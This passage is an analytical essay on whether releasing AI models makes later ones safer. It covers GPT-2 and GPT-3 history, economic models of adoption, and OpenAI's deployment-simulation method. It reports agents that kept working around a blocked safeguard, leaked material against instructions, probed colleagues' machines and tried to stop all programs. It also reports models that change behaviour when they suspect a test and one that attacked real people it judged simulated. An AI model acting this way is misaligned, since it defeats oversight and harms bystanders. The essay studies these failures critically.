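Products may also help safety regardless of how a laboratory divides its computing power. OpenAI argues that developers learn how to make the next model safe by releasing the current one. If that is right, keeping models in the laboratory harms safety, because a company without customers misses lessons that would help make its next model safer.

### The argument for iterative deployment

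OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, argues from a forecast of gradual progress that releasing one system helps make the next safer. The company once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, with systems jumping from toy problems to transforming the world. A developer who expects this has only weak systems to practise on, and has to treat them as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one of them. If so, each system will resemble the one before, and the current model is the best available guide to the next.

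OpenAI hopes that by releasing models it will learn how people use and misuse them, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI sooner. Earlier benefits are a good reason to release a model, but they do not make the next one safer. Society's adaptation helps indirectly. A bank that has already dealt with faked voices is better prepared for a model that fakes them more convincingly, even if that model has no better safeguards. Sutskever came to favour gradual release for much the same reason.

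The claim that release makes later systems safer needs three premises:

1. Each new system is only a little more capable than the last.
2. What developers learn from one system still holds for the next.
3. When a released system fails, people can repair the damage and correct the fault before something worse happens.

OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might then limit them to trusted users or restricted settings, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

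Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another.

Some later steps have been large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take more than about six. A company that had learned to supervise its models by reading their working would have found this less useful for Astra.

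### What GPT-3's customers taught OpenAI

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it was particularly worried about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading text on a large scale. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common.

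Experience also led OpenAI to doubt one of its safeguards. People running influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. It then let a few customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

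Academic tests had not prepared OpenAI for this. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, and others grouped very different problems together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although the harm usually came from what the model wrote. OpenAI built its own tests, along with software to detect prohibited content. It then used that software to filter the training data for later models, directly applying what it had learned from an earlier model's customers.

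This is good evidence that release can correct a company's mistakes about misuse. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and it wondered what kinds it was missing. It had also opened GPT-3 gradually, to customers whose plans it reviewed, so its experience supports a supervised service more than an unrestricted release.

Most of these lessons were about how people misuse a model, and people will probably try to use the next one to sell dubious medicines too. GPT-3 only produced text when someone asked for it, so its customers could teach OpenAI very little about what an AI agent might do if left to work alone for a day.

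### The dispute over GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared malicious use. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and many academics thought the fears were exaggerated or a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. In a 2025 statement, the company described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

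Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this. He had been closely involved in the decisions about GPT-2. In posts quoted by Nolan, he said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He said that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

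Brundage's account fits the sequence of releases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI released the model in four sizes and studied what happened after each release, which it would have had no reason to do if it expected to learn nothing from a weak model. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

His larger concern was the burden of proof. He thought that, under the statement, worries counted as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Evidence of harm from a release does not exist before the release, so a company that won't stop without it will nearly always go ahead.

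The full GPT-2 did no great harm, which suggests the original fears were excessive. But this does not prove the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI did not know in February how the release would turn out. It also could not take back the model's weights once it had published them, which gives anyone who believes in learning from release a particular reason to be cautious about publishing weights.

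Other critics rejected iterative deployment more generally. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said gradual releases could expose people to harmful abilities before developers had dealt with them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of large language models, called the statement an excuse to release systems without testing them properly in isolation. OpenAI said it would test risky models in secure settings and might limit who could use them, but it described limited access as a measure for future models with unacceptable risks. With GPT-2, it had started with limited access and widened it as it learned more.

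### Aircraft and Linux

Patel reminded Sutskever that aircraft and Linux had become safer through use. He could not think of any other field of engineering in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to do so. He added that nobody knows how people will interact with a superintelligence or use it, so gradual access would also help people prepare.

The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, supports much of this. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in flight near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified the parts they suspected but did not find the cause. Flights resumed in March, and in April a second Comet broke up near Naples. British investigators then put a Comet's body in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers applied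 the lesson to later airliners.

The Comet's designers had tested the cabin before it carried passengers. But an earlier, more severe test had made the section they used more resistant to fatigue, so it lasted much longer than the cabins in service. The fault their test had missed showed up in use, as Patel would expect.

Yet investigators found the cause with a laboratory experiment that the manufacturer could have done before anyone died. Patel contrasts thinking about safety with learning from use, which leaves out tests like this one. The airline also resumed flights without knowing what was wrong, and the 21 people on the second Comet died. Learning from failures makes a product safer only if people stop using it until they understand the failure.

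AI companies can do some of this more easily than airlines can. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o from all its users within days, while an airline has to repair each aircraft. But AI companies have less time to learn about each product. An airliner may stay in service for 30 years, so mechanics come to know its weaknesses, while an AI company may replace its best model after two months. AI testers also have a problem that aircraft inspectors don't, because some models change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test.

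### A failure that nobody can repair

After the losses near Elba and Naples, engineers could study the wreckage while other aircraft stayed on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people could not learn from a misaligned superintelligence's failure and try again, because it would be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach if something breaks.

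Developers would therefore have to learn everything they needed from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these lessons would be reliable when they mattered most. A system that cannot overpower people may behave well because it has good aims or because misbehaving would not work. Developers could see the same behavior in either case, and would find out the reason only once the system was powerful enough to overpower people.

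Iterative deployment could still work if developers knew when they were approaching that point and stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to know. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, describes the field as largely "flying blind". It says that new insights may be necessary, but that today's AIs might "quietly cross some threshold" without them.

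The best reply is that any laboratory that builds superintelligence must eventually turn it on for the first time, and one that has released nothing beforehand will have seen fewer failures by then. The objection is therefore a reason to wait much longer or not to build superintelligence at all, but it does not favour a straight shot over gradual release.

A gradual approach may also produce failures serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive. If abilities grow in small steps, some misaligned system will probably try to escape control before it can succeed, and developers can then look for the cause while they are still in charge. A warning of roughly this kind came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other companies without doing much damage.

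This reply depends on the small steps that Trager questioned. It also assumes that a system too weak to succeed will try anyway, and will not hide its intentions until it is stronger. Neither assumption is safe enough to rely on when everyone would die if it were wrong. The reply therefore gives a good reason to prefer gradual release to sudden release, but only weak support for the claim that gradual release is safe.

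Sutskever told Patel that it would help if people could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he was not sure how. If someone could work out how powerful a system can get before its failures become irreparable, a cap would keep systems below that point.

The objection also applies before release, because a dangerous enough system could cause an irreparable failure while its developer is still training it or using it internally. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

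### What OpenAI's staff found in 2026

The best-documented example of a company learning about safety from use involved its own staff and no customers. OpenAI had designed a model to work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. The company let a limited number of staff use it and monitored what the model did. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had behaved in ways that none of the company's existing tests had caught.

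When earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the job. This led it to publish its training schedule in the public contest, against its instructions. In another task, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem, and it kept trying after a safeguard stopped its first attempt. It described this effort openly in its comments and written reasoning.

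Many of OpenAI's safeguards checked one action at a time, which works reasonably well for an assistant that does a few things and then waits for a reply. But a model that runs for hours or days can take many steps that each look acceptable and together produce a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in later use. Because its models tended to forget instructions during long jobs, it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole job, looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the work and alert the user. The user can then inspect what happened and let the job continue if the alarm was false.

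The company then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor went from catching 20% of unwanted actions to 50%, or from 80% to 99%. The replays were also imperfect, since the model did not necessarily try the same thing again. A small set of old failures is a good check that a repair worked, but it is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen.

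Readers may also disagree with OpenAI about what counts as low severity, since two of the missed cases did little damage partly because the model's actions failed. In one, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

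The unauthorised publication was harder to undo than an internal mistake. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, but the method had already spread, even to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. The leaked method, a better way to train a small model, was fairly harmless, but a company could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It strongly supports part of that idea, because real work revealed faults that tests had missed, and the company used them to improve the model, its tests and its safeguards. But all of this happened before any customer had access. A public release would have exposed more people to the same faults and made a pause more disruptive. The case is therefore much better evidence for limited, monitored use than for public release.

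Staff cannot discover everything. OpenAI's employees were unlikely to use GPT-3 to sell dubious medicines, and OpenAI still launched the flattering GPT-4o after a small trial. Limited use is a good way to learn what a model does when left to work, but a company eventually needs a wider range of users to learn what millions of people will do with it. It can add those users gradually and keep the ability to stop.

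### Why laboratory tests are losing force

A laboratory would have less need to learn from a model's use after release if its tests reliably predicted the model's behavior. Such prediction is becoming harder because models often suspect they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

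The 96% means that AISI could hardly ever observe Mythos 5.2 in that test without the model considering the possibility. It does not mean that nearly all of those results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting differently. AISI treats this as part of the wider decline in monitoring that it reported in December 2026. The technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties supervision depends on are weakening faster than its researchers had anticipated.

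Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a second AI judged whether the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a significant choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or might take a risk because it thinks the situation isn't real.

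There is some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by saying that this was part of a test of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer that ran obvious tests would see a much more honest model than its customers would get.

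OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference. A false purpose had the opposite effect to the true purpose. For example, a model that thinks it is in a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. Researchers could correct for a test that always made models look 20% better, but an effect that depends on what each model guesses about the test is much harder to correct for.

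Models can also mistake real use for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

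Evaluators should therefore not dismiss bad behaviour because the model described the situation as unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do just as much damage.

These findings strengthen the case for observing models in real use, where there is no test for them to detect. But they also mean that release is riskier, because a company that trusts its tests less knows less about a model at release. It will learn more of what it needs to know after customers are already relying on the model.

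### Predicting a new model from old conversations

OpenAI has tried to get some of the lessons of release beforehand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that works as follows:

1. Take a representative sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users.
2. Delete the current model's last answer from each one, and have the new model answer instead.
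3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often known kinds occur.
4. After the release, make the same count in real conversations and compare it with the prediction.

The company tried this on four releases in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or misleading users about which tools the model had used. For GPT-5.4, researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the real results. For the earlier models, they made their predictions afterwards, which is a weaker test.

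The method correctly predicted whether the rate of prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which collects conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in only seven. The method's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

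The models also did not seem to detect the simulation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem of models detecting tests by testing them on real people's requests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with a simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not better overall. Its advantage was in the 11 behaviours that changed most, where it was more accurate for eight.

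The simple assumption that nothing would change did so well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. This supports OpenAI's belief that it can learn about the next model by releasing the current one, at least when the two are similar. It is also consistent with Trager's warning, because the study didn't test a jump to a very different kind of system. A developer would most need a prediction for such a jump, which is also when assuming no change would be least useful.

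The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with perfectly realistic tools, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

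The method might still have caught the problem when it first appeared. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the conversations it studied. When researchers later simulated that release, their automatic search found the hacking. OpenAI could have known about it before any customer did, but only by using customers' conversations with the previous model.

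Agents are harder to simulate, since a single job may involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI used 120,000 jobs that its staff had given to GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave when used inside the company. Another AI imitated the tools' responses. After improvements, an AI judge did little better than chance at telling the simulated jobs from real ones.

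A laboratory without customers, such as SSI, could use a weaker form of the method with public conversations, and so could outside evaluators. In a companion study, OpenAI had five of its models answer roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. Having customers therefore improves a laboratory's predictions, but it can get a good part of the benefit without them.

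The method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, but rarer faults could still do a lot of harm in a popular product. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent ten messages each, a fault that appeared once in a million messages would occur 12,000 times a week. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex. Its chat simulations replaced only one answer at a time, so they would not show a model gradually misleading someone over a month.

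Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. People would ask a much more capable model for different things, and its new abilities could make a familiar request dangerous. OpenAI recommends continuing to have testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because they can look for failures that have never happened. If nobody could repair a failure, the testers would have to catch it the first time.

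## When learning from release is worth the harm it risks

A company that releases a model partly to find its faults faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

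Leaded petrol is a good example. In a guest article for Business & Finance, the economist Joshua Gans recalls that Thomas Midgley Jr. invented a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking but caused lead poisoning. Carmakers and refineries came to rely on it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies they could easily correct and to keep alternatives available. AI companies can partly follow this advice. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users because it ran on computers OpenAI controlled, but no company can recall weights it has published.

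Economists have recently built mathematical models of this choice for AI. They disagree about whether uncertainty about harm is a reason to go slower or faster.

### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting transformative technologies slowly. They imagine an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the greater the damage.

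They also assume that people learn simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch once

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *G* is what the sector gains each year by using the new technology, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is its total loss if it could not.

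In their example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% a year and *η* is 50%, so a sector that adopts at the start has about a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck in a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%, and switching makes sense for more sectors. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. The new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

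A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, but only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. It will be more dangerous by the time a disaster strikes, and so much of its benefit lies far in the future that a short delay loses little. If the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Another reason for the example's long timescale is the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old. If it started twice as productive, the same formula would predict that about a quarter of sectors adopt it immediately in the 0.6-point case. AI is already far better than older tools at some work, including programming, so the model supports gradual adoption of AI more strongly than it supports a 40-year timescale.

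In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could keep it out of the sectors where it might do the most harm until it looks reasonably safe, and let other sectors adopt it sooner.

### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover AI's harms only by using it, and that more use makes discovery more likely.

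His model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit *b* and, if it is harmful, does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If everyone uses a harmful AI in the first period, they know about the harm by the second and can stop. Let *μ* now be the probability that AI is harmful. People who expect to learn nothing should adopt it only if *b* > *μd*. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 4, this means that *μ* must be below 25%. People who will learn from the first period should adopt it if

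*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

The extra term is the benefit they get in the second period if the AI turns out to be harmless, and *δ* is how much that period counts compared with the first. With *δ* = 0.9, adoption is worthwhile for any *μ* up to about 39%. (Gans's manuscript has a sign error in its simplified version of this condition, which makes the limit look higher.) When *μ* is between 25% and 39%, people should try an AI that they expect to do more harm than good in the first period, because they can keep using it if it proves harmless and stop otherwise.

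The answer changes if they cannot stop. Gans works out how the chance to learn would affect early adoption in four situations:

| How people learn about harm | They can stop using AI | They cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

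Optimists here are people who would adopt AI even if they expected to learn nothing more about it.

Gans can accept that AI might do a great deal of damage and still recommend faster adoption. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether people have to use AI to discover the damage. If they do, how much use is worth the risk depends on whether they can stop. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about the damage without using AI, but they call this a simplification and say that adopting a technology early in a few sectors might teach people something. The two papers are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

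Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where conditions resemble those outside, as they do for many medicines and building materials. He expects less from them when people change their behaviour in response to a product. GPT-4o supports this, since OpenAI's tests did not detect the model's flattery. But the company found serious faults in a later model while only its staff were using it, so learning by using AI does not always require a public release.

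Gans also notes that by the time a harm appears, companies may have committed so heavily to one design that regulators have no good alternative to switch to. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Gans would have governments support research on other designs beforehand, even if companies are not using them.

### Testing on a limited group

A developer can also start with a few users. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a test on *n* people reveals useful information about a model's harms with probability (*n*/*κ*)^*α*. Here *κ* is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something, and *α* is less than one, so each additional tester raises the probability by less. If *κ* is a million and *α* is a half, the first 10,000 testers give a 10% chance of learning something, and the next 10,000 add only about four percentage points.

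If society is fairly sure that the harm is small, the developer should release the model to everyone at once. If society is very unsure, the developer should test the model on a limited group. The best size for the group depends on how useful the information would be and how much harm each extra tester would cause. This assumes that the developer can withdraw the model afterwards. Otherwise, the results would come too late to use, and testing a model whose expected harm exceeded its benefits would be pointless.

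The assumption about early testers holds better for common faults than for rare ones. If a fault appears once in a million uses, 10,000 uses have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A small test can therefore show how a model usually behaves but miss a rare disaster.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and suffer little of the harm their models do. Developers therefore test on more people than society would want, and sometimes release a model society would rather they withheld. Making them pay for the harm doesn't fully solve this, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A regulator could set a tax in advance that corrected for the developer's optimism, but the developer could lie about its beliefs to lower the tax.

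They would instead have a regulator decide in two stages. It would first allow the release or require a limited test. After a test, it would allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. More than 50 financial regulators already let companies test products on a limited number of customers.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of this kind of testing. The example fits only partly, because Anthropic gave its partners the model for defensive work, so learning about its risks was at most one of the aims.

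### A worked example

These economists mostly ask whether to adopt a technology that might be harmful. A laboratory must also consider whether releasing one system will make the next, stronger one safer. The example below uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the three papers.

Suppose there is a probability *p* = 0.2 that a model has a serious flaw, which will do damage *H* = 1,000 if it reaches the next system. If the laboratory holds the model back, its researchers find the flaw with probability *r* = 0.4. The expected loss is

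*p*(1 − *r*)*H* = 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 120.

If the laboratory releases the model and the flaw exists, it does damage *h* = 10 straight away, but customers' use reveals it with probability *d* = 0.5. The release also leaves less time for research, so the researchers' own chance of finding the flaw falls to *s* = 0.1. The expected loss is

*ph* + *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*H* = 2 + 90 = 92.

Release is better with these numbers, but small changes can reverse the result. If *d* is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the loss from release rises to 128. The two choices have equal losses when *d* is about 0.34. If *d* stays at 0.5 but the immediate harm *h* is 200, the loss from release is 130. In that case, the losses are equal when *h* is 150.

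Release also has benefits, and when *d* is 0.3, release is the better choice if they are worth more than 8. But if customers would get the model later anyway, only the benefit of having it earlier should count. A company that would suffer only a tenth of the damage would gain from releasing the model if it earned more than 0.8 by doing so, even if nobody else gained anything.

Multiplying (1 − *d*) by (1 − *s*) assumes independence, meaning that researchers are equally likely to find the flaw whether or not customers' use reveals it. But some flaws are hard for anyone to find. If researchers found only flaws that customers' use also revealed, the original loss from release would be 102 instead of 92, still less than 120.

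The outcome is much worse if the flaw appears only in the stronger system. Customers using the current model could not reveal it, and researchers studying that model would probably miss it too. Holding back would then lose 200 and releasing would lose 202, so a laboratory that feared such a flaw would have a reason not to build the next system yet. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a flaw of this kind that would cause damage nobody could repair.

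The laboratory could also try a limited release. Suppose this reveals the flaw with probability 0.4, does damage of only 1 and leaves researchers a 0.3 chance of finding it themselves. The expected loss is about 84, less than for either original choice. Someone who prefers full release would have to argue that a limited release is much less likely to reveal the flaw than assumed here, or that the public would lose a lot by waiting.

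The example leaves out competitors, who could change the answer in either direction. If a rival is about to release a model with the same flaw, holding back prevents less harm, but the laboratory can also learn from the rival's customers. A release might also push rivals to hurry and cut their own research short. The example assumes that a laboratory can repair any flaw it finds, which is doubtful for some kinds of misalignment. Nobody has good estimates of *r*, *d* and *s* for the flaws that matter most.

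### Bostrom on how long to wait

In the example, the only loss from waiting is the benefits that customers miss. Bostrom also counts the people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient could die before then.

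Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research reduces this chance by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, which saves 2 people in 100 on average. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model with delay, 2.5 people in 100 die of other causes during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting loses about 2 in 100. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and Bostrom calculates a best delay of about eight months. If the initial risk were 80%, the best delay would be nearly 14 years.

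The figure of 2.5 in 100 is too high for a short wait. Bostrom turns his average of 40 remaining years into a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year for everyone. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. Using that rate in the same formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since death rates will rise as the people alive today get older. The difference is also smaller in versions of the model that assume life will be much better after a successful launch, but the simplest version still overstates the harm of a short wait.

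Bostrom prefers to pause between building AGI and deploying it widely because he assumes safety research makes the most progress during that period. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, and at 25% a year for the year after that, so it drops by roughly half in total. Progress then slows, and further waiting usually loses more lives than it saves.

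In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He expects the pause to be so productive that he would often speed up the work before it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when his two periods of fast progress end. Because these lengths come largely from his assumptions, the model supports pausing while safety research is going well more than it supports choosing a particular date. Another version of the model fits this better because developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and waiting longer if it fails.

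On this view, the most valuable lessons come from studying a finished system before its release. That is closer to the laboratory-first approach than to iterative deployment. But Bostrom also worries that a long pause would leave people with less experience living with weaker AI. His model places all the risk of a misaligned AGI at launch, which leaves out the dangers of internal use.

A company ahead of its rivals could pause without anyone's permission, but only until they caught up. Bostrom estimates that current leads last a few months. That might be enough for the shortest pauses he recommends, but not for one of 1.3 years. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he fears it might move the research into military programmes or become permanent.

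### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Critics mainly object to Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the calculation leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. A commenter on the paper's online version argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality.

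Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this view is correct and wanted to examine one part of a more complicated ethics on its own. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers may remember his comparison with surgery and forget the condition attached to it. The comparison is also imperfect, because a patient who refuses surgery does not prevent anyone else from being born.

Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the model assigns to them. He thinks most would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people who are more cautious about gambling with their lives, which lengthens some of the delays without changing the general pattern, but he doesn't discuss asking for their consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.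 This is close to the public support that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence demands, and it would rule out a launch by one company based on its own calculation.

Someone who takes humanity's long-term future into account may still favor launching superintelligence eventually. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching it against the continuing risk of other catastrophes. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A few percent is far below the 97% in Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching.

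Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be good for humanity as a whole. Bostrom adds that old or ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young, healthy people. The people deciding when to launch may therefore have personal reasons to go ahead even when most others would be better off waiting.
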